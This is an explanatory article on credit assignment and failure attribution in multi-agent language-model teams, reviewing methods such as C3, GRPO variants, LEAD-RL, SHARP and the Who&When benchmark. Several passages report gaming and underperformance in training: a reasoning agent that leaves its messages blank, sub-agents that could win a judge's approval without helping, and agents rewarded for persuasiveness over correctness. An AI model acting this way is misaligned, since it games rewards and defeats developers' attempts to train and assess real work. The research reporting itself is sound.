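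The main test team has two agents, both running the small language model Qwen3-4B. A Reasoner writes a plan for a maths problem, and an Actor uses the plan to write an answer, which scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. To credit a plan, C3 restores the record from just before the plan and has the Reasoner write several alternatives. The Actor then answers from each plan several times, since the same plan may lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Each plan's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other plans.

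Suppose there are four plans and the Actor tries each of them four times.

| Plan | Correct answers | Average score | Average of the other plans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |

Each plan is compared only with the other plans, so a good plan doesn't raise the standard it has to meet. If the reset is exact, the credit is correct on average without a trained critic, and the only error is random.

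The size of that error follows from the number of runs. If σ² is the variance of a single run's score, an average over c runs has a variance of σ²/c. The average of the other n − 1 plans adds σ²/((n − 1)c). With B = nc runs in total, the variance of the credit is

σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

For a plan that works half the time, σ² is 0.25, the highest possible value for a score of 0 or 1. With four plans and 16 runs, the variance is 0.25 × 16 / (16 × 3) = 0.083, which is a standard deviation of about 0.29. The +0.33 for plan 1 is barely more than one standard deviation above zero and could easily be luck. Halving the error would take 64 runs. In training, such errors partly cancel out over thousands of problems, but judging one particular message takes many more runs.

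The four credits in the table add up to zero, and an agent's expected credit over the messages it tends to write is always zero. C3 can therefore rank an agent's messages but can't show whether the team needs the agent. If every plan the Reasoner writes is equally useful, every plan gets a credit of 0, even if the Actor would fail without one. C3 is suitable for training but not for deciding which agents to pay or remove.

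Chen and colleagues also tried deleting the Reasoner's plan, using a three-agent team in which a Verifier checks the Actor's work. They looked at 52 questions on which the choice of plan affected the score and strongly influenced the final answer. Deleting the plan changed the success rate by an average of 0.20 in either direction. But the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, so although it mattered which plan the Reasoner wrote for these questions, having a plan raised the success rate by only 0.02 on average.

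### How good the credits are

To test C3's accuracy, the researchers ran each alternative another 16 times and used the results as a reference. C3's rankings, based on four runs per alternative, correlated with the reference rankings at 0.69 on average. Two independent references correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score possible on this test.

A critic trained on C3's runs from 400 other decision points reached 0.29. Retraining it on two and four times as many runs did not close the gap. However, this critic was a small text model that scored each new message without running anything, while C3 had 16 runs at every decision point in the test. A larger critic might do better, but a developer who can do the runs has little reason to rely on one.

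The researchers then trained the two-agent team with C3, with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the team got 82.8% right after training with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO. C3's lead over MAGRPO averaged 8.28 points over five training runs. On two sets of easier problems, C3 and MAGRPO scored about the same.

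These results come from a setting that limited each message to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team scored 88.5% on MATH500 before any training and 89.5% after training with C3. MAPPO reached 88.9%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. Much of the 8-point lead therefore probably came from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the longer setting. With a budget of eight final answers per problem, the Reasoner writes two plans and the Actor writes four answers to each, for a total of ten messages instead of the sixteen needed for eight separate runs. C3 uses the same eight answers to test the two plans and to provide alternatives for the Actor.

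### Why longer chains are harder

Reliability fell sharply in most of the longer workflows. The researchers split each alternative's four runs into two pairs and checked whether both pairs ranked the alternatives in the same order. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for the first message of the two-agent chain, 0.16 with three agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. These averages exclude the many problems on which one of the pairs gave every alternative the same score, for example because every run succeeded.

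The noise formula does not include the number of agents, and the measured noise stayed within 10% of the formula in all six workflows. But the variance in the alternatives' true values fell from 0.077 in the two-agent chain to 0.003 in the ten-agent chain. The first agent in the longer chain, the Reader, only restates the problem, and nine agents work on it afterwards, so one restatement is about as good as another. According to the researchers' model of reliability, ranking the Reader's messages as consistently as those of the Reasoner in the two-agent chain would take about fifty times as many runs.

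Length alone doesn't explain the drop. When the Reasoner and Actor took two turns each, reliability was 0.46, much higher than with three agents, even though the chain had four messages. The researchers measured only the first message of each workflow, and a later message might matter more. For a team of hundreds, it would make sense to rerun the team from a few messages that could plausibly change the result.

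### Cheaper comparisons

Two related methods avoid most of these runs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes CCPO, which handles a Thinker that reasons about a problem and a Solver that answers it. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone, so the Thinker gets nothing if the Solver would have succeeded anyway. This is leave-one-out for a two-agent chain. The same method can't calculate the Solver's credit because without the Solver there is no answer to score, so the Solver learns from a mixture of the team's score and its own solo score.

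In the main comparison, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points with all four models. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, it scored 10 points higher with one model and 12.5 lower with another. CCPO also used extra scored answers, so even the consistent gains on MATH500 don't show that it makes better use of the same budget.

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant for cases where scoring is the most resource-intensive step, such as a trial with real robots. The method uses scores from ordinary runs to fit a simple model in which each agent's action raises or lowers the score by a certain amount. Like C3, it then has the later agents continue from alternative actions, but it estimates the resulting scores with the fitted model. An agent gets credit for its own estimated contribution and for any change it causes in what later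 agents do.

In the olive-oil team, searcher A adds value only if B is absent, so a sum of fixed, separate contributions can't represent their redundancy. Deshmukh and colleagues deal with this by adding terms for pairs of actions. In a game where two agents win only if both choose odd numbers or both choose even ones, the pair terms raised the share of reward variation the model explained from 18% to 64%. But the number of terms grows quickly with the size of the groups, and free text has to be sorted into a limited number of categories before the model can use it.

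C3 did badly in COSAC's comparison, which gave each method the same number of scored runs. In simulated teams of ten, the average shortfall from the best possible reward was 0.102 for COSAC, 0.125 for a shared reward and 0.273 for C3. C3 also learned more slowly than a shared reward in a team of four small language models answering science questions. The apparent conflict with the MATH500 result may come from how the two experiments used C3's runs. In the two-agent maths team, the runs that tested the plans also tested the answers, whereas in COSAC's comparison C3 needed extra scored runs for each agent, which left fewer chances to update the team. C3's advantage in training may therefore be limited to short chains or to tasks where scoring takes few resources.

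COSAC's own results with language models are less firm. In a coding test, its shortfall during training was 61% smaller than with a shared reward, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward. Without that task, the shortfall was only 24% smaller.

### When the record is not enough

C3's credits are exact only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool call results, memory contents, and decisions about which agent acts next. The record can omit a random element if the rerun can draw it again from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. If anything else is missing, such as a change an agent made to an outside database, Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee.

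Zhang proves a more general version of this result. The average difference between two branches is an unbiased measure of an action's effect if both start from the same restored state and have the same later agents, stopping point, scoring and sources of randomness. The argument also relies on Zhang's hidden coin example, where the same logs fit both a world in which message 1 helps and one in which it does harm.

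Restoring the coin in a rerun distinguishes these two worlds. The team fails in the first world when message 0 is sent after heads, and in the second when message 1 is sent after tails. If the rerun restores only the text and the coin is now stuck on heads, message 1 still looks helpful in the first world. In the second, both messages always succeed, so message 1 looks harmless even though it does damage on average.

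Small numerical differences can change a language model's next word, so feeding the old text back in does not exactly resume the original computation, even when the model has no tools. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to measure how much their results vary.

Most situations outside a computer can't be restored to an earlier state. If a customer leaves after reading a rude email, the company can't go back and send that customer a different one. It could send two versions of the email to randomly chosen customers and compare the results, but that would give the average effect across customers, not the effect on the one who left.

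The effect of a different decision is sometimes easier to estimate in a market. The wholesaler can't go back to March and wait, but one contract hardly affects the world price of olive oil. The November price would have been about the same either way, so an accountant can work out what waiting would have cost. This would not work for a buyer so large that its own order moved the price.

A patient's condition, by contrast, depends directly on the treatment. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI assistant treating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one case the treatment fails. The researchers estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead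 of mechanical ventilation. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to the clinician and the AI making different decisions afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition.

These figures rest on an assumption about how chance affects the patient. Different causal models can fit the same observations but differ on what would have happened to this patient under another treatment. The assumption selects among these models, but patient data could never show it to be wrong, because it is compatible with any set of observed frequencies. A hospital that used such a figure to blame the AI would be relying partly on this assumption.

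### Separating skill from luck

C3 averages over chance by running each alternative several times. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) try to hold chance fixed by asking how a particular run would have ended if the agent had acted differently but had the same luck. For the wholesaler, this would mean comparing "buy" with "wait" when the unforeseen export ban happens in both cases.

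The main test is a game of 100 steps in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action decides whether the agent scores 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the equivalent of a coin toss near the start decides the score, and nothing the agent does later has any effect. With a shared score, the final action would get credit after every lucky win.

The method treats the agent's actions at different steps as the players in a Shapley calculation. It resamples some of the actions from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own, and simulates the result. When the new run reaches a situation from the original run and takes the same action, the method reuses the original outcome, including any part determined by chance. Otherwise, it samples a new outcome.

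A shortened game shows the arithmetic. The agent makes only the first and final choices, both at random, and the coin toss comes immediately after it enters the luck branch. In one run, it enters the skill branch, makes the right final choice and scores 1. Redrawing only the first choice gives an average score of 0.75, a loss of 0.25, because half the time the agent returns to the skill branch and scores 1, and half the time it gets a coin toss worth 0.5. Redrawing only the final choice gives an average of 0.5, a loss of 0.5, and so does redrawing both. Averaging the loss each choice adds over the two possible orders of redrawing gives the first choice a credit of 0.125 and the final choice 0.375.

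After a win on the luck branch, the final choice correctly gets 0. The first choice, to enter the branch, gets 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, so luck still affects its credit in any single run and averages out only over many runs.

When the researchers added heavy random noise to the rewards, their method learned the game more reliably than every method they compared it with. Without the noise, several of the others did as well or better. The method needs a simulator to produce the alternative runs, which can take a lot of computation. In a second game, where the agent had to resist a tempting shortcut at every step, the method needed the fewest attempts to learn but not the fewest simulated steps in total.

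The choice of baseline matters here just as it did for difference rewards. In a small maze, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. If the baseline is an agent that acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, with less for those after the door. If the baseline agent walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the few moves in the first room that the baseline agent would have got wrong.

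## Training research teams on one final answer

Re-running a chain from one message is practical when a run has a few short messages. A team of agents that searches the web can take hundreds of steps to answer a question, and its developers usually have a single score for all of those steps, based on whether the final answer matches the answer key.

In such a team, a main agent, or orchestrator, writes a brief for each sub-agent. The sub-agents search separately and send back short reports, which the main agent merges into an answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example from their own system in *From Delegation to Coordination*. A user asks how many extras (runs not credited to a batter) there were in a cricket match from the 1980s, and identifies the match only by clues such as a rare kind of dismissal. The main agent thinks of five possible matches and sends a sub-agent to check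 each one. Four reports rule out a match and the fifth confirms every clue. The main agent adds 20 extras to 14, answers 34, and the team scores 1. It isn't obvious how much credit a sub-agent should get for reporting that one of the other matches ended in a draw.

Developers have tried leaving the sub-agents untrained, giving them the team's score, filtering that score through a judge, and rewarding them for their measured effect on the answer.

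### Freezing the sub-agents

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so it doesn't have to decide which sub-agents deserved credit for the final answer. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator learns to use their reports much as it learns to use search results. Moonshot's stated reason is that "a correct final answer does not guarantee flawless subagent execution", and a wrong answer doesn't mean that every sub-agent failed. Keeping the sub-agents fixed also means that the orchestrator doesn't have to adapt to partners that are changing at the same time, and such changes can make training unstable.

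Freezing leaves the orchestrator's credit uncertain. Zhang points out that when an orchestrator starts a sub-agent and the run succeeds, the run might have succeeded anyway. An orchestrator can also settle into doing everything itself and never learn that delegation helps. Moonshot therefore added a reward for starting sub-agents. That reward alone would encourage the orchestrator to start many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, so the company added another for subtasks that the sub-agents finish. Both rewards shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the final result.

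In broad searches, the swarm scored 79.0% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, while a single agent scored 72.8%. The swarm also finished up to 4.5 times faster. These results show that using a swarm helped, but not whether freezing was the best way to train it.

The obvious drawback of freezing sub-agents is that they never improve. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Chinese company Ant Group by continuing from the same checkpoint and training either the main agent and sub-agents together or the main agent alone. Training both gave higher scores on three web-research benchmarks throughout the comparison. However, the sub-agents learned from a mixture of the team's score and a judge's evaluation, so the result doesn't show that the team's score alone would have been enough.

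### Giving everyone the team's score

The simplest way to train every agent is with a shared team reward. Most recent systems convert it into a group-relative advantage, which comes from a training method called GRPO. The developer runs the team several times on the same question and compares each run's score R with the others:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of the group's scores and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so σ is also 0.5. The two successful runs get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and the two failures get −1. Every message in a run receives that run's advantage. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

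Suppose that in the first run, a sub-agent confidently recommended the wrong cricket match, but the main agent checked the scorecard and rejected the recommendation. The misleading report still gets +1, and training makes similar reports more likely. If a sub-agent in the third run found the right match but the main agent ignored it, that sub-agent's report gets −1.

As with the formatter in the olive-oil team, these errors cancel out over enough runs, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose half of the runs contain a certain kind of report, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. The report's average advantage is about +0.1, but in any one run the advantage is roughly +1 or −1. After 100 runs with such a report, the standard error of the average is still about 0.1, as large as the effect.

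A shared score has the advantage that an agent can't raise it just by looking useful. A sub-agent that pads its report with citations earns nothing extra unless the team answers correctly more often. Moonshot's experience with extra rewards shows the risk of rewarding anything else, since an agent can easily collect a reward for starting sub-agents without doing any good.

Shared scores have also worked well in games. In 2021, Chao Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO, which trains all players on the team's reward using a critic given information about the whole game. It often matched or beat more elaborate methods on StarCraft battles, the card game Hanabi and simulated football. But simulators can easily supply millions of moves, which gives errors in assigning credit time to cancel out. Wu and colleagues' longest training run on web research had 60 updates of about 128 team runs each, or fewer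 than 8,000 team runs.

Some failures of shared scores come from how developers scale them. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained a team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent or an answer agent. Suppose the verifier calls the search agent once in each of the four runs above except the first. The search agent's advantages are then +1, −1 and −1, which average −0.33. On average, training therefore discourages whatever the search agent did, even though the verifier decided when to call it.

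Feng and colleagues still give each agent the team's score but calculate the mean and standard deviation over only that agent's steps. The search agent's scores of 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so its advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, which add up to zero.

The change had a large effect when each agent had its own copy of a 7-billion-parameter model. With ordinary GRPO, the team learned not to call the search agent, and its accuracy averaged 28.0% across seven sets of questions. Using separate statistics for each agent raised the average to 43.8%, compared with 42.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. When all three agents shared one model, the change raised accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute the collapse under ordinary GRPO to unusually large training updates, which their method mostly removed. They acknowledge that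 the method does not solve the problem of dividing credit among agents and turns.

### Agents that stop contributing

A common objection to shared rewards is that they allow free-riding. If one agent can solve the problem alone, the other gets the same reward for doing nothing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found free-riding in ReMA, a system for solving maths problems. One agent plans and monitors the work, a second does the reasoning, and they take turns until they have an answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its message blank or repeated what the planner had written.

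The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message, so the next agent in effect couldn't read it, and checking how much the predicted next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after. Instructing the agents not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

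A shared reward doesn't fully explain this, since the praise and blame for a blank message that makes no difference should also cancel out. Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to another part of the formula, which divides each run's training signal by its number of turns. Suppose two runs both succeed with an advantage of +1, but one takes two turns and the other six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the shorter run and 1/6 in the longer one. Other things being equal, the choices that led to the shorter run get three times as much reinforcement. Early in training, the runs with lazy agents also had fewer turns.

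The argument holds only for successful runs. When both runs fail, the formula implies that the division favours the long run, because each turn in the short run gets three times the penalty. Zhang and colleagues write that it still favours the short one. Their experiments are better evidence against the division. When they left it in an otherwise improved system, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks they checked, including from 52.3% to 47.9% on a set of olympiad problems.

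To fix this, they remove the division by turns, add a reward for messages that influence the next one, and let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. They estimate a message's influence by grouping messages that express the same idea in different runs and averaging the effect of hiding each one, which requires no extra runs. A restart earns a reward if hiding the old work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

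With a 7-billion-parameter model, the new system averaged 58.4% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. ReMA's training reward dropped to zero after 150 steps, while the new system's stayed stable. Removing the influence reward lowered accuracy on the same four benchmarks by 1.8 to 10 points.

However, rewarding influence is risky because a wrong message that misleads the other agent also has a great deal of influence. The score for the final answer discourages such messages, but a system that relied mainly on the influence reward would encourage agents to be persuasive whether or not they were right.

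### Letting a judge block the wrong credit

A sub-agent's report is a natural unit to assess because it answers a specific brief and contains its own evidence. Hong and colleagues have a language model grade each report. A sub-agent earns 0.1 for a valid format, 0.4 if the team's answer is correct, and up to 0.5 for the quality of its work, as judged by the model. They argue that putting more weight on the team's answer would penalize sub-agents that did good work for mistakes made elsewhere, while putting more weight on the model's grade would let sub-agents pursue high grades without helping the team.

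Even with this balance, a judge's grade can outweigh the outcome. If quality is graded from 0 to 1, a sub-agent with the top grade in a failed run earns 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while one with the lowest grade in a successful run earns 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

In LEAD-RL, Wu and colleagues (some also at Ant Group) give the judge a smaller role. The judge labels each report helpful, neutral or harmful, but the label can only block a team advantage that has the wrong sign. The main agent always receives the team's advantage. For the four runs that scored 1, 1, 0 and 0, the rule gives each report the following advantage.

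| Outcome of the run | Helpful report | Neutral report | Harmful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Failure | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The misleading cricket report in the successful run gets 0 instead of +1, and the good report that the main agent ignored gets 0 instead of −1. The method then scales these values down so that a run with many sub-agents doesn't dominate training.

The judge sees the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the sub-agent's search results. It doesn't see the team's answer, so it can't label every report helpful just because the team succeeded. A report that rules out a plausible wrong match can count as helpful, while one that states the right answer without evidence counts as neutral. If the judge's stated confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the report also counts as neutral. Judging a report this way is easier than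 predicting what a team would have done without an agent, which judges did poorly in the tests described earlier.

The researchers compared several ways of training the same model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. They measured speed by critical-path cost, which counts the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel batch. If the main agent takes 10 steps and runs three sub-agents in parallel that take 20, 30 and 80 steps, the critical-path cost is 90 steps, although the team takes 140 steps in total.

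| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical-path cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Both roles, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

LEAD-RL was 2.49 points more accurate than shared credit, and its critical path was 24.5% shorter, even though the reward did not depend on speed. After training with shared credit, helpful reports were rarer and harmful ones more common than before, as one would expect if shared credit reinforced the wrong reports. But the same model judged the reports in training and in this comparison, so LEAD-RL's sub-agents may partly have learned to write reports that this model rates highly.

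The gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in speed. Training with shared credit or with frozen sub-agents left the team less accurate than the starting checkpoint, and LEAD-RL beat that checkpoint by only 1 point. The LEAD-RL run also lasted 60 updates, compared with 34 for shared credit. After 30 updates, both teams answered about 55% of their training questions correctly, but the critical path averaged 132 steps with LEAD-RL and 226 with shared credit. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports save the main agent from repeating searches, though they didn't test this.

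The filter also weakens the main defence of shared rewards. Suppose a team succeeds half the time and one of its reports has no effect on the answer. The report's average advantage is zero if the judge labels it neutral, but +0.5 if the judge labels it helpful, because it then gets +1 after successes and 0 after failures. A sub-agent can therefore gain by impressing the judge without helping the team. The evidence requirement makes this harder but doesn't remove the incentive. The judge also needs the correct answer, which comes with benchmark questions but won't be available to the olive-oil wholesaler until November.

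### Paying for the difference a report makes

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method that measures each sub-agent's effect on the team's answer. It hides one sub-agent's contribution from the record, leaves everything else unchanged, and has the team answer again, repeating this for every sub-agent. The marginal credit is a leave-one-out score, although the name SHARP refers to Shapley values.

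The full reward has three parts:

reward = 0.9 × team score + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × share of valid tool calls

The main agent's marginal credit is proportional to the average of its sub-agents' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. SHARP then converts the rewards into group-relative advantages using separate statistics for each agent, as in Dr. MAS.

In one run, the team had to find what percentage of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. A sub-agent found sources giving 92% for Ashkenazi Jews, and the team answered correctly. With that report hidden, the main agent guessed 85%, so the sub-agent's marginal credit was 1. Its total reward would be 1.9 if its tool calls were valid. In the same run, a sub-agent whose report made no difference would get 1.0.

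A misleading report that the main agent rejects also gets 1.0, because the answer stays correct when the report is hidden. LEAD-RL would block that credit. However, SHARP gives a sub-agent nothing extra for impressing a judge. Like leave-one-out, SHARP handles redundancy poorly. Hiding a report may also fail to remove its influence, because the main agent may have used it to write later briefs, which stay in the record.

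The researchers tested the marginal credits on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require linking several facts. Accuracy was 47.00% without marginal credit, 47.60% with credit for the main agent only, 48.00% with credit for the sub-agents only, and 50.76% with both. The combined gain of 3.76 points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. However, the test had only 200 questions, so the separate gains are only one or two questions each, and the standard error of a single score is about 3.5 points. SHARP also beat the strongest shared-reward method on three other benchmarks, which is more reassuring, though its lead on one of them was only 0.2 points.

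Measuring the credits nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. Even after training, only 13.0% of sub-agent calls had positive marginal credit and 4.4% had negative credit. The remaining calls, more than four-fifths of the total, made no difference to whether the answer was right. Some of them were probably redundant, and others may have helped with questions that the team got wrong anyway.

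One of the negative credits went to a sub-agent whose facts were correct. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The sub-agent reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't yet exist, so the team answered that no formal party held the office. With the report hidden, the main agent answered "Democratic-Republican", which the scoring accepted, so the sub-agent's marginal credit was −1. The credit accurately measured the report's effect on the score, but the team learned from it to prefer the answer key's mistake.

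## Finding the agent that caused a failure

After a failure, a developer wants to know which agent to repair and where in the log the problem began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests whether language models can find both by reading the log. Its dataset, Who&When, labels the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team in which an orchestrator directs agents that do work such as browsing the web and reading files. Its logs have up to 130 steps, while the other systems' logs have at most 10.

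Three experts wrote the labels. Each took a third of the logs, picked one agent and one step as the cause of the failure, gave a reason, and marked the choices they doubted, 15 to 30% of the total. The three then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per log.

The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest one counts. The experts didn't test this by correcting steps and rerunning the teams, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened. Their instructions were also to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which need not be the earliest.

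The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one message at a time and stops at the first that looks wrong. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. These are the averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question:

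| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The paper's headline results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step, but these came from different methods. The method that was best at identifying the agent did worse than random guessing at identifying the step.

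The judges were more reliable over many runs. On Magentic-One's logs, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures, even though they were often wrong about single runs. A developer could use a tally like this to decide which agent to work on first, but it wouldn't justify penalizing an agent's owner for one particular failure.

### How much the judges have improved

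*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published step accuracy has risen from the original 25.5% to 52% on the algorithm-built systems, and from 8.8% to 28% on Magentic-One. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a newer method, EMFA, which had the highest step accuracy on both sets in that paper's own comparison. All the methods compared were still much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

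Some of the early failures came mostly from the prompts and uncertain labels rather than the model's ability. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the Magentic-One logs and reminded GPT-4o of the labellers' instructions, which raised its step accuracy from 6% to 24%. They also reread 29 of the logs and found the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

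In one of the uncertain cases, the team started over several times with new plans and went wrong in a different way each time. In one attempt, the orchestrator told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both made a mistake, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently review 289 logs and mark every step they thought had caused the failure. The experts disagreed about which steps were to blame in up to about 60% of cases.

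A judge can also score well without understanding the run. Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that ignored the log's contents. On Magentic-One's logs, always naming the last step scored 12%, more than any of the three original methods. In some sets of airline and retail customer-service runs, the same rule was right 67 to 96% of the time. Most of those runs failed because the agent gave up, and the labels mark the step where it gave up as decisive.

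Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read, so *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems that includes the prompts, messages and tool results each agent received. A judge that could search these records and knew the correct answer identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of cases and the faulty step in 30.3%. When it could see only the agents' outputs, it scored 54% and 17%. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised the full-record scores to 66.7% and 33.3%. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. On Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third, probably because a bad plan may cause no visible problems until much later.

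Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) reports that researchers created the Who&When Pro dataset by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed, so they know the culprit in each. But inserted errors may not resemble natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains cues that make the labels easier to guess. In another benchmark, which mixes the two kinds of error, a classifier that read one message at a time beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but lost to it on natural ones.

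### Changing the suspect and running again

DoVer tests a language model's diagnosis of a failed run by correcting the suspected mistake. It divides the run into separate attempts and asks the model for the likely mistake in each. It then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point and has the agents continue from there three times. On the Who&When tasks, 17.6% of the edited runs succeeded. The rate was 27.5% on an easier set of general questions and 49.0% for a different team of agents working on school mathematics.

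Most of the tests on the Who&When tasks (61%) were inconclusive, often because the agents failed to carry out the new instruction. About 16% confirmed the suspected mistake and 18% refuted it. In one case, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added one, DoVer could repair the run.

A successful rerun is also weak evidence by itself, since the team might have succeeded on a second try anyway. DoVer's success rates don't subtract such cases, but *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does, in tests with single agents that do office work for a simulated online shop. A judge reads a failed run and replaces one action. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from the original one, and the judge's score is the difference between the two success rates.

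In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven judges rewrote the email. All five continuations succeeded after each rewrite, compared with one of five after the original, so each judge scored +80 points. Another judge changed the amount of an earlier refund. All five of its continuations failed, while three of the five controls succeeded, so it scored −60 points.

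Replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time, so an uncorrected success rate can greatly overstate a judge's ability. Over 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at +51.3 points, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was decisive but ranked eighth at repairing the runs. An action can also repair a run by making up for an earlier mistake, without showing which agent made it.

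Like C3, these tests also need to restore the original situation accurately. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored 24 saved states several times each, in a simulation where tools failed at random. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but at the higher failure rate they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases, because the saved state left out the position of the random-number generator. Agreement among reruns therefore doesn't prove that they match the original.

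### One culprit or several

Who&When and TraceElephant each attribute a failure to a single agent, but by different rules. TraceElephant selects the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. Suppose the wholesaler's team has only one searcher, which misreads the crop forecast, and a checker that is supposed to compare the report with its sources but misses the error. The searcher is responsible under the Who&When rule, because correcting its mistake would have made the run succeed. But the team could still have recovered until the checker approved the report, so TraceElephant's rule assigns responsibility to the checker.

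Many failures have no such point of no return. Naagarajan and Streif checked every stage of 596 failed customer-service runs and found that the goal became unreachable in only 66. In the other 530, the agent stopped while success was still possible.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation allows an outcome to have several causes. The everyday test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. By that test, neither searcher in the original olive-oil team caused the success, because the other would have supplied the forecast. Halpern and Pearl allow other facts to be changed before the test is applied. Roughly, A's message is a cause if, after some change such as removing B, the team succeeds with the message and fails without it. The change must also leave intact the process by which the message actually led to success.

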